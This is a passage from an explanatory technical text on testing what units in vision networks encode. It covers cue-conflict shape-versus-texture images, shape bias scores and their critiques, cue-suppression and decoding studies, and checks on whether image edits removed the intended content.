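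The pictures also revealed errors in some automatic labels. In a classifier for freight and passenger cars, one influential direction had the label "tracks". The edited pictures showed that it stood for a central view down a receding track, often with no car left, rather than for rails anywhere in the image. Many of these edits rearranged the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so they give stronger evidence against the old label than for a new one. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the check confirms only that the coefficient moved, not that the change corresponds to a concept people recognise.

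### From a suggestion to a test

A unit-guided counterfactual can be used to form a unit hypothesis but not to confirm it. The search changes the picture until the activation changes, so the activation change is weak evidence that a person has named the right cause. In the fiddler crab example, someone compared two pictures and chose the word "sand", but the unit might respond to a fine-grained texture or a pale brown colour that appears and disappears with the sand.

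Testing the hypothesis requires new photographs and an editor that has no access to the unit. An instruction-based editor could replace the sand on a beach with short grass, or add sand but no crabs to a courtyard. Adding a pale brown carpet instead would test whether the unit responds to the colour, and adding dark volcanic sand would test whether the texture is enough. As with the guidance scales, the researcher should choose and check these edits before looking at the activations. If adding or removing ordinary sand has little effect across many photographs, then either "sand" is the wrong word or the search found a pattern that has no simple name.

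## Replacing texture while keeping shape: cue-conflict images

A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a unit labelled "cat" could respond to either. Removing the cat removes both. A cue-conflict image separates shape from texture by replacing an object's texture with that of another class, while trying to keep its shape and other properties. For example, it might show a cat with the skin of an elephant.

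Researchers have mostly used cue-conflict images to study which class a network predicts, and much less to study single units. The debate about those predictions also matters for testing units, because much of it is about whether the images separate shape from texture.

### How style transfer defines shape and texture

Most cue-conflict images come from neural style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* to repaint photographs in the style of famous artworks. The method takes a content image and a style image and searches for a third image that matches the content of the first and the style of the second. It measures both matches with the feature maps of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects.

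To compare content, it checks every channel i at every position j. If F is the activation for the new image and P the activation for the content image, then

content loss = ½ × Σ (Fᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ)², summed over all channels and positions

Gatys and colleagues used a fairly deep layer for this, which constrains what is where in the picture but not the exact pixels.

To compare style, the method multiplies the activations of two channels at each position and adds up the products:

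Gᵢⱼ = Σ Fᵢₖ × Fⱼₖ, summed over all positions k

The table of these sums for all pairs of channels is called a Gram matrix. It records how strongly features respond and which of them occur together, but not where. Suppose one channel has the values 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions and another has 0, 1, 0, 1. The sum is 2 for each channel paired with itself and 0 for the two channels paired together. Rearranging the positions so that the channels read 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 leaves the sums unchanged, but the content loss between the two arrangements is 2. A striped pattern and a picture divided into two halves would therefore count as the same texture with different content.

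The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to reduce a weighted sum of the content loss and the differences between Gram matrices in five layers. Hardly any of the photograph's content remains if style is weighted too heavily, and the style is poorly matched if content is. Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that content and style cannot be completely separated, and that usually no image matches both perfectly.

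"Shape" in these images therefore means the arrangement of a network's deep features, and "texture" means statistics that ignore position, which aren't quite the everyday meanings of the words. Early channels respond to colour, so the Gram matrices also capture colour. Deeper channels can respond to small shapes such as an eye, so the statistics capture those shapes too, wherever they occur.

### A cat with elephant skin

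In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to test what convolutional networks rely on. They had first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which the networks recognised much less well than people did. But the networks had not been trained on such pictures, so unfamiliarity alone could explain the result. Style transfer produced images with more natural statistics.

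Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car, clock and bottle, and 48 texture images, three per category. For animals, the texture was usually skin or fur. For many man-made things, it was many copies of the same object, such as rows of bottles. They replaced any source image that at least one of four networks misclassified. They then made five hybrids for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 images in all. The shape and texture categories were the same in 80 of these and conflicted in the other 1,200.

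Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers mapped their 1,000 ImageNet classes to the 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shares were:

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
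| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In a control experiment, people who were told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture still chose the shape a substantial part of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that changing the training images can change this preference. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 10.0% of the repainted ones, so the repainting removed most of the useful local detail. When ResNet-50 was trained on the repainted images instead of the originals, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. The training and test images came from different style-transfer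 methods, which makes it less likely that the network had just learned one method's artefacts.

### What the shape bias score leaves out

The usual summary of these results is the shape bias score:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of images that the model assigns to the shape's category and n_t the number that it assigns to the texture's category. All other answers drop out. Two invented models, each tested on 1,200 images, show why this matters:

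| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 240 | 60 | 900 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 880 | 220 | 100 | 0.80 |

Model A fails to recognise either cue in three quarters of the images, yet it gets the same score as Model B. The score can also rise when a model gets no better at recognising shapes. A model with 300 shape answers and 900 texture answers scores 0.25. If retraining cuts the texture answers to 300 and leaves the shape answers unchanged, the score doubles to 0.50.

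*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same formula but computes a score for each category and reports the median, so its figures may not be directly comparable with a score pooled over all images.

### Texture all over the background

The content photographs have white backgrounds, but style transfer covers the whole frame, so a cat given elephant skin also has elephant skin as its background. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Convolutional networks combine local evidence from all positions, so texture that fills the picture has an advantage over a shape that occupies only part of it.

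Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) measured the effect of the background in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. They faded the background to white in six steps without changing the object. Their test, modeled on experiments with young children, compared each image with one that had the same shape and one that had the same texture, and recorded which was closer in the network's second-to-last layer. With the full background, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched by shape in only 2% of trials. With a white background, it did so in slightly more than half, and the vision transformers did so in 70% to 80%. The share of shape matches rose steadily in every model as the background faded. The pattern was very similar when they used the classifier's predictions instead.

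All models still matched by shape more often than by texture when Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions. The matching shapes therefore didn't score well only because they lay in exactly the same place.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 86 models in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used the ordinary cue-conflict task and a shape bias score corrected for accuracy. Masking the background raised the scores substantially, by about as much as training on stylized images did. A test of how well a model represents an object's shape should not depend so heavily on the background.

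Like a fixed fill, a white background adds a sharp outline, here around the shape being tested. Part of the rise may come from this outline, and the experiments do not separate its effect from that of removing the background texture. Geirhos and colleagues had tried cutting textures out along an object's silhouette and placing them on white, which weakened their networks' texture bias but did not reverse it.

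### Cues that people cannot name

The texture images also contain more than texture. Burgert and colleagues point to colours and pieces of outline that survive the transfer, for example in a boat covered with parts of chairs. A "bottle texture" made from rows of bottles contains bottle shapes. They also note that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have led unsure participants to choose the shape. The control with different instructions doesn't rule this out, because it used the same procedure.

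*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the shape and texture cues in hybrid images carry information about each other. It compared models' accuracy for each class on the hybrids with their accuracy on pure silhouettes and line drawings. Accuracy on the hybrids' shapes correlated with accuracy on line drawings but hardly with accuracy on silhouettes, which suggests that the hybrids preserve inner contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the hybrids' textures also correlated with accuracy on the pure shapes. This is consistent with the texture cue containing some shape information, although some classes may be easier to recognise from any cue.

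Their strongest evidence is an online study in which 22 participants tried to name both cues. Participants named the shape correctly in 78% of cases and the texture in only 42%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed with each other at 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. In some images, however, the texture hides the shape, as when elephant skin covers a keyboard. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

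These figures affect how to interpret the gap between people and networks. If people often cannot tell what the texture is, some of their 95.9% reflects having no other answer to give rather than a preference for shape.

### Sixteen labels out of a thousand

The cue-conflict test counts only the ImageNet classes that belong to its 16 categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test records "cat". With this restriction, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested identified the shape in 20% of the hybrids and the texture in 30%. With all 1,000 classes available, the figures fell to 4% and 21%. Many of the recorded "shape decisions" were therefore not the class that the network ranked first.

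The restriction matches the task given to people, who also chose from 16 options. Lifting it lowers the shape bias of a standard ResNet-50 only slightly, from 0.22 to just under 0.20. The change is larger for some other networks, and it can be an increase. The shape bias of one ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples rose from 0.74 to 0.90.

### Testing each cue in its own image

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture in separate images. It contains 6,000 pictures from 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass and iPod, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. To make a shape image, they segment the object, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object and rearrange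 them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

The model ranks all 1,000 classes for each image, and the score is the average of 1/r over the images, where r is the rank of the correct label. Ranks of 1, 2, 4 and 100 on four images would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.44. Counting the shape label as correct gives the shape sensitivity, and counting the texture label as correct gives the texture sensitivity. The preference for shape is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

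The new benchmark reorders models considerably. The table shows four versions of ResNet-50 from Kim and colleagues, with the preference calculated from their sensitivities:

| Training | Old shape bias | New shape sensitivity | New texture sensitivity | New shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Blended and partly masked images (recipe C1) | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
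| Ordinary and stylized ImageNet | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial training (L2, strongest setting) | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Of the four networks, the adversarially trained one has by far the highest shape bias on the old test but is the worst at recognising pure shapes, while the one with the lowest shape bias is the best. Among vision transformers, Swin and CMT, which combine local and global information, recognise the new shapes better than the plain ViT, although Swin shows less shape preference than ViT on the old test.

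The replacement also has weaknesses. Its shape images, white contours on black, are as unfamiliar to a network as the drawings that Geirhos and colleagues abandoned. Kim and colleagues answer that convolutional networks still classify 46% of the shape images correctly, which limits the problem without removing it. They validated the benchmark by checking that its results for different training methods matched their expectations, including their assumption that adversarial training should favour neither cue. The results also depend heavily on the choice of categories. With less distinctive categories, even training designed to promote shape had no detectable effect (p = 0.919, compared with 0.018 for the chosen ones).

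More fundamentally, the new images contain no conflict between shape and texture. A network could recognise an hourglass from its contours and a strawberry from its surface, and still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. REFINED-BIAS measures how well a model can use each cue alone, which the old score does not, but it cannot show which cue prevails when the two conflict.

### The same pieces in two arrangements

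Doshi and colleagues test shape without setting it against texture. Their object anagrams are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. To make a pair, a diffusion model denoises a single image in both arrangements at once. At each step, it estimates what noise to remove so that the first arrangement looks more like a wolf and the second more like an elephant. It then puts the pieces of the second estimate back in the order of the first arrangement and combines the two estimates.

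Because the pieces are identical, a model that only detects which local patterns are present cannot tell the two pictures apart. The score is the percentage of the 72 pairs in which the model classifies both pictures correctly, choosing among nine animals. Guessing would score about 1.2% (1 in 81). New patterns could appear where the pieces meet, but networks that only see small patches scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the seams evidently provide little information.

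A ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Two vision transformers of the same size had ImageNet accuracies of about 75% and 76%, but the first, SigLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, scored 77.8%, while the second, trained on class labels, scored 23.6%. Across the 86 models, the anagram score correlated with shape bias at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylized images raised shape bias considerably but left the anagram score almost unchanged. Such training may teach a network to ignore texture without teaching it how an object's parts fit together.

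### Which part of the original claim survives

When style transfer spreads one class's texture over another class's shape and the whole background, standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classify the image by its texture. None of the objections overturns this result. Kim and colleagues reproduced it with their own set of networks, and it also holds when all 1,000 classes are available as answers. The objections do undermine the wider reading that these networks cannot recognise shapes or that they generally depend on texture, since a cue can prevail in a conflict simply because there is more of it in the image.

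Among newer models, the preference for texture or shape varies with training. Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet still gave 66% to 79% texture answers in Kim and colleagues' tests with all classes. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) likewise finds that standard image encoders favour texture on a smaller cue-conflict set, and that adding language to the training shifts them towards shape. Among models trained on much larger collections, all three versions of DINOv2, which learns without labels, significantly favoured shape on the original images. Only one of three OpenCLIP models, which learn from captioned images, did. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that vision-language models tend to use shape by default, and that asking them for the texture changes their answers only somewhat.

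### Reading a unit on a cue-conflict image

The same images can test a unit hypothesis if one reads the unit's activation instead of the predicted class. Suppose a unit labelled "elephant" gives these invented activations:

| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Elephant, ordinary photograph | 5.0 |
| Cat on a white background | 0.2 |
| Cat shape, elephant skin over the whole frame | 4.4 |
| Cat shape, elephant skin inside the outline only | 1.9 |
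| Cat shape, clock texture over the whole frame | 0.3 |

The third row suggests that elephant skin excites the unit without an elephant's shape, and the last row makes it unlikely that stylization alone is responsible. The smaller area of skin can explain nearly all of the fall from 4.4 to 1.9, without any special role for the background. If the unit is a channel averaged over positions and the cat fills 40% of the picture, an even response to skin would give about 0.4 × 4.4 = 1.8.

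Units in VGG-19 need particular care, because style transfer uses that network to make the images. The Gram matrix includes the sum of each channel's squared activations over all positions. For a channel in one of the five matched layers, style transfer therefore optimizes the hybrid to excite the channel about as strongly as the texture image does, so the channel would seem to respond to texture whatever it detects. Cutting a texture out along a silhouette avoids this circularity, as does telling an instruction-based editor to cover the cat in elephant skin without changing its outline or the background.

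## Which cue wins, which is needed and which is encoded

Researchers often use cue-conflict images to answer three different questions:

- **Preference:** which cue decides the output when the two disagree?
- **Reliance:** how much worse does the model perform when one cue is suppressed?
- **Encoding:** what information do the units inside the model carry?

The shape bias score answers only the first. A unit hypothesis is a claim about the third.

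### One network, three answers

In a made-up example, a network sorts pictures into cats and elephants. Its last hidden layer has 100 units: 30 respond to the outline of a cat, 30 to the outline of an elephant, 20 to fur and 20 to elephant skin. Each outputs 1 if its feature is present and 0 otherwise. The score for a class is the weighted sum of that class's units, with a weight of 0.1 for outline units and 0.5 for fur and skin units.

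| Image | Cat score | Elephant score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, ordinary photograph | 13 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat shape with elephant skin | 3 | 10 | Elephant |
| Elephant shape with cat fur | 10 | 3 | Cat |
| Cat with the fur smoothed away | 3 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat cut into squares and shuffled | 10 | 0 | Cat |

The network classifies by texture whenever texture and shape conflict, so its shape bias is 0. It still classifies the cat correctly when either cue is removed, so it doesn't need both. Yet 60 of its 100 units track shape, so labelling a randomly chosen unit "texture" from the conflict results alone would be wrong 60% of the time. The texture preference comes from the weights applied after the units, and an output score cannot separate the effect of those weights from what the units respond to.

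### Suppressing one cue at a time

In addition to criticising the cue-conflict test, Burgert and colleagues measured reliance directly. They suppressed one cue in ordinary photographs and recorded how much accuracy remained:

- For shape, they cut the image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, which they call global shape. A 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the object's parts, or local shape.
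- For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

On 800 ImageNet photographs, the bilateral filter roughly halved two measures of fine detail, while the brightness gradients still correlated at 0.86 with those of the originals.

They tested twelve models and twenty people on 16 categories with 50 photographs each. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from written class names, which avoids the silhouette icons of the original cue-conflict study. The table shows the accuracy that remained as a percentage of accuracy on the unedited photographs:

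| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
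| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained on captioned images) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Every observer's performance fell most when local shape was suppressed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this dependence. The photographs were mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so the figures apply to easy images. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88.0% depended more on local shape than on texture. Zebra, corn and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

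The order of the cues changed for other kinds of images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Suppressing shape harmed performance the most for everyday photographs. The medical networks depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. The networks for aerial and satellite images were the most sensitive to loss of texture, perhaps because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns.

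Shuffling also adds straight edges where the squares meet, much as a fixed fill adds an outline. Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of these edges by copying only the grid lines from shuffled images onto intact ones. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% with the lines alone and 6.9% with full shuffling. The lines therefore caused nearly half of the loss, although they also interrupt a few real contours. For the ResNet-50 with modern training and a 4-by-4 grid, the scores were 87.0% and 83.7%, so most of the small loss came from the lines. The shape figures in the table therefore probably overstate reliance on shape.

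### Matching the damage

Comparing the columns of the table also assumes that shuffling and smoothing remove equal amounts of useful information, which Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenge in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. A larger drop after shuffling can mean that the model depends more on shape or that shuffling damages the image more. Measures of edges and fine detail don't distinguish between these explanations. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by five pixels greatly lowers its score for preserved shape, although anyone can still recognise the object.

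Their correction, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), estimates how much harder an edit makes it to tell the categories apart:

1. Describe each unedited image by a fixed set of wavelet features, which record patterns at several scales and positions. No neural network is involved.
2. Find the combinations of these features that best separate the 16 categories, and keep them fixed from then on.
3. Compute J, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories.
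4. Repeat the third step with the edited images to get J_edited, and compare:

SDI = 1 − J_edited / J_clean

If J is 3.0 for the clean images and 1.2 after blurring, the SDI is 1 − 1.2/3.0 = 0.6. A shape edit with the same SDI is a fair comparison with the blur, at least by this measure.

Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of a Gaussian blur, which suppresses texture, and of a grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under the blur than under the distortion. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

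The calibration may not be the main reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed both edits. In a pilot test with one setting of each edit, before any matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion, and only EfficientNet lost more under distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under distortion. Gaussian blur also damages shape more than the bilateral filter. It reduced the gradient correlation to 0.57 in this study, compared with 0.86 for the bilateral filter in the earlier one, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may be due to damaged shape. Applying the index to shuffled and bilaterally filtered images would help show how much of the reversal is due to the calibration.

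The index also depends on its wavelet features. If a network uses category information that these features miss, two edits with equal SDI can still destroy different amounts of that information. The criticism of unmatched comparisons still holds, and it also applies to single units. A unit whose response drops more after shuffling than after smoothing is not necessarily a shape unit.

### Reading shape from hidden layers

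We can't infer what a network's hidden layers contain from the cue it prefers or relies on. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested this by decoding. They showed cue-conflict images to networks trained on ImageNet, froze the networks' weights, and trained linear classifiers on the activations of one layer. One classifier had to name the shape and another the texture, each from 16 categories, so guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. The test images used source photographs and textures held out from the classifiers' training.

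| Network and layer | Shape decoded | Texture decoded | Network's own answer matches shape | Network's own answer matches texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, before final averaging | 66.2% | 80.9% | 15.7% | 44.9% |

Both networks classify images by texture more often than by shape, yet their late layers contain enough information to identify the shape in most images. In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture. The decoded and output columns aren't fully comparable, because the decoders were trained on cue-conflict images and the networks were not. A large gap between the columns still shows that a layer can contain information that doesn't determine the network's answer.

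Shape became harder to decode through AlexNet's later layers and after ResNet-50 averaged each channel over its positions. Some of the shape information in a convolutional layer lies in where its channels are active, so tests that define a unit as a channel average lose that information.

Decoding results are also evidence about a whole layer rather than any one unit. A linear classifier can combine hundreds of weak signals, so shape could be easy to decode even if no single unit closely tracked it.

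### Counting shape and texture units

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to estimate how much of a layer encodes each cue. They took photographs containing a single object and used style transfer to give each one five different textures. The method then has four steps:

1. Make shape pairs, each showing the same photograph in two textures, and texture pairs, each showing photographs of two different classes in the same texture.
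2. Record each unit's activation on both pictures of every pair. Call the two activations a and b.
3. For each unit, compute the correlation across all pairs of one kind. A unit that tracks shape should respond similarly to both pictures of a shape pair, so its activations on those pairs should rise and fall together.
4. Combine the correlations into a score for each cue and convert the scores into shares of the layer's N units.

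The correlation for one unit is

ρ = Cov(a, b) / √(Var(a) × Var(b))

The mutual information between a and b measures how much can be learned about one activation from the other. If the activations follow a normal distribution, it is at least −½ log(1 − ρ²). Islam and colleagues use this bound to justify the correlation as a measure of what a unit encodes.

The last step follows *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020). A third, "residual" category covers everything other than shape and texture and always gets the maximum score. With s as the average correlation over all units, the estimated number of shape units is

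N × exp(s_shape) / (exp(s_shape) + exp(s_texture) + exp(1))

Islam and colleagues describe the scores as sums over all units, with N, the number of units, as the residual score. The exponentials of such large sums would differ enormously, so the published counts seem plausible only if the scores are first divided by N. With that division, the formula gives about 401 shape units, 661 texture units and 986 residual units for a layer of 2,048 units with average correlations of 0.1 for shape and 0.6 for texture.

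These are the estimates for the last stage of several networks, each with 2,048 units:

| Network | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-152 (deeper), trained on ImageNet | 371 | 661 |
| BagNet-9 (sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels), trained on ImageNet | 276 | 841 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylized ImageNet | 536 | 477 |

The order makes sense because the network that sees only small patches has the lowest shape estimate, and training a network on repainted images raises its estimate. That training also made the network prefer shape on cue-conflict images, but the estimates for the first three of its five stages hardly changed, with shape going from 14.6% to 14.8% of the units in the third stage. Two networks with opposite preferences can therefore have very similar early layers by this measure.

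The formula divides up the whole layer according to average correlations, so the 349 units reported for shape in ResNet-50 are not 349 particular shape detectors. A few strongly shape-driven units can give the same count as many weakly driven ones. The formula also never returns zero. If every correlation were zero, it would still assign about 434 units to each cue, more than the 349 reported for shape.

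ResNet-50's shape and texture counts imply an average correlation of about −0.06 across shape pairs, which could be negative because of how the pairs were designed. The two pictures in a shape pair always have different textures, drawn from only five, so if one has the texture that excites a unit most, the other cannot. A unit driven only by texture would therefore have an expected correlation of −0.25 across shape pairs, which lowers the shape estimate. Islam and colleagues caution that the absolute numbers depend on the residual score and the conversion formula, but they consider the results comparable across networks. They also expect biases in the estimate to cancel when shape is compared with texture.

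They also removed the 300 units most specific to each category and measured how well a small added network could still outline and name objects. For the ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, the score for assigning the right class to each pixel fell from 53.7% to 25.8% without the shape units, 27.9% without the texture units and 30.1% without the residual units, which supposedly encode neither cue. This order fits the labels, but removing the residual units did nearly as much damage as removing the others. When the added network only had to outline the objects, the score fell further without the texture units (from 76.4% to 55.0%) than without the shape units (to 58.6%).

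### From single neurons to directions

More recent work applies the paired-image idea to video. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022) uses pairs of videos to estimate how many units encode what single frames show and how many encode change over time. Its follow-up, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), also covers units that encode both jointly.

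*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) focuses on units with mixed responses. Suppose one neuron outputs c + s and another outputs c − s, where c depends on an image's content and s on its style. Both neurons respond to both properties, so neither "content" nor "style" is a good label for either one. But half the sum of their outputs is c and half the difference is s, so the two properties are separate in combinations of the neurons, though not in individual neurons.

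Saha and colleagues search for such combinations using image pairs that show either one scene in two styles or two scenes in one style, much like the pairs Islam and colleagues used. They report that vision models represent content and style in separable groups of directions, even though the same neurons take part in both. They tested this in vision models by checking whether an image's nearest neighbours in each group shared its content or its style. They ran stricter tests on recurrent networks trained on simple cognitive tasks. In one type of network, switching off learned groups of directions could disrupt one task without disrupting the other, which switching off selected neurons could not do.

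Their "content" includes object identity and layout as well as shape, so the result doesn't isolate shape. But it suggests that when a neuron responds to both cues, a learned feature direction may be a better unit to label than the neuron itself.

### Testing one unit with cue-conflict images

To test a unit, one reads its activation on every combination of two shapes and two textures. Suppose a unit labelled "zebra" gives these invented activations:

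| | Plain leather | Zebra stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa shape | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Zebra shape | 0.8 | 5.0 |

Adding stripes raises the activation by 2.8 on the sofa and 4.2 on the zebra, an average texture effect of 3.5. Changing the sofa into a zebra raises it by 0.6 with leather and 2.0 with stripes, an average shape effect of 1.3. The unit responds mostly to stripes, so "stripes" is a better label than "zebra", but neither is complete because stripes have a larger effect on a zebra than on a sofa. Testing only a striped sofa would have shown only that stripes can excite the unit.

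All four pictures, including the ordinary-looking zebra and sofa, should come from the same editing process. Otherwise, artefacts of style transfer would affect only the mismatched pictures. The stripes should also cover the same area on both shapes.

With many shapes and textures, researchers can apply the correlation method of Islam and colleagues to one unit without converting the result into a count. A high correlation across shape pairs means the unit responds to something that stays the same when the texture changes. This could be the object's outline, its position or the layout of the background, since both pictures come from the same photograph. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the response, so a unit that varies between 0.01 and 0.02 can score as high as one that varies between 1 and 10.

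*Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) uses an index based on the size of the variation. It applies the index to model neurons that imitate cells in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain:

sensitivity = (SD_shape − SD_texture) / (SD_shape + SD_texture)

SD_shape is the standard deviation of a neuron's responses across a set of shapes, and SD_texture is the standard deviation across a set of textures. Values of 2.0 and 0.5 give an index of 0.6, which indicates greater sensitivity to shape. The index is 0 whenever the two standard deviations are equal, whether the neuron varies strongly or weakly with both cues, so they should be reported alongside it. The index also doesn't show which shape or texture excites the neuron, so labelling a neuron "zebra" requires its activations for the individual shape-texture combinations.

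## Checking that only the intended content changed

An edit meant to remove a concept may leave it in place, in which case an unchanged activation is no evidence about the unit. The edit may also change other content, which could then explain a drop in activation. Researchers therefore need one check for whether the concept is present and another for edit locality, the degree to which an edit changes only the intended content.

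Editors that do well on one check can do badly on the other. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EdiVal-Agent*, scored 16 editors on both. These are four of the results for a single edit per photograph:

| Editor | Edits that followed the instruction | Preservation of other content (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 37.4% | 76.9 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext (dev version) | 60.0% | 95.3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit (August 2025) | 72.9% | 84.2 |
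| GPT-Image-1.5 | 75.2% | 94.5 |

An editor that returned every photograph untouched would score 0% in the first column and 100 in the second.

### Is the concept still there?

Asking a vision-language model is the easiest way to check whether something is present in an image, but it is unreliable because these models tend to report what is usually there, even when it is missing. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, edited an expected part out of an object in each of 118 photographs, and people discarded the failed edits. Ten vision-language models then classified the part as clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. They reported it as visible in 93% to 98% of cases on the original photographs, but as not visible in only 44% to 75% of cases on the edited ones. Even when the prompt included a simulated detector result showing that the part was absent, most models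 stayed below 75%. Letting three of the models crop and zoom hardly helped.

Missing parts are hard to check because the rest of the object suggests that they should be there. Removing the rails from under a train is this kind of edit. The problem was already documented in 2024, when *AutoHallusion* showed GPT-4V reporting bar stools in a kitchen after an edit had removed them.

This error affects removals and insertions differently. Suppose 80 of 100 edits worked, and the checking model is right 95% of the time when the concept is present but only 50% of the time when it is absent. For removals, it accepts 40 of the 80 good edits and 1 of the 20 failures. Nearly all the accepted images are sound, but half the good edits are lost. For insertions, it accepts 76 good edits and 10 failures, so about 12% of the accepted images lack the concept the researcher thinks is there.

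An open-vocabulary detector is the usual alternative. It takes the name of an object and returns boxes with confidence scores, and the user sets the threshold score that counts as a detection. Guo and colleagues tried two detectors. At a common threshold, OWLv2 did reasonably well at not reporting removed parts, but it missed some parts in the original photographs. At a lower threshold, it found more of them but confused similar things, such as a fountain's water outlet and its drain hole. YOLOE found only about 70% of the parts in the originals, even at a very low threshold.

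A detector that misses the concept will make a failed removal look successful, so it makes sense to run it on the source image first. If it misses a train there, its failure to find one in the edited image is not evidence that the train was removed.

Detectors seem to be better than vision-language models at checking edits to whole objects. Chen and colleagues used a detector alone to check removals, insertions and replacements, and a vision-language model on cropped objects to check colours and materials. Over all types of edit, this combination agreed with human raters 81.3% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the vision-language model alone. The raters agreed with each other 85.5% of the time. Removals were among the edits where the detector did clearly better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the vision-language model reporting objects that weren't there.

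### Comparing pixels inside and outside a mask

The most detailed published check of locality belongs to Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT), the method for testing vision-language models' explanations with edited photographs. The 2025 version had no check on the edits. Ding and colleagues mentioned segmentation masks and the perceptual distance LPIPS only as possible improvements. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, then added what they call localized edit verification:

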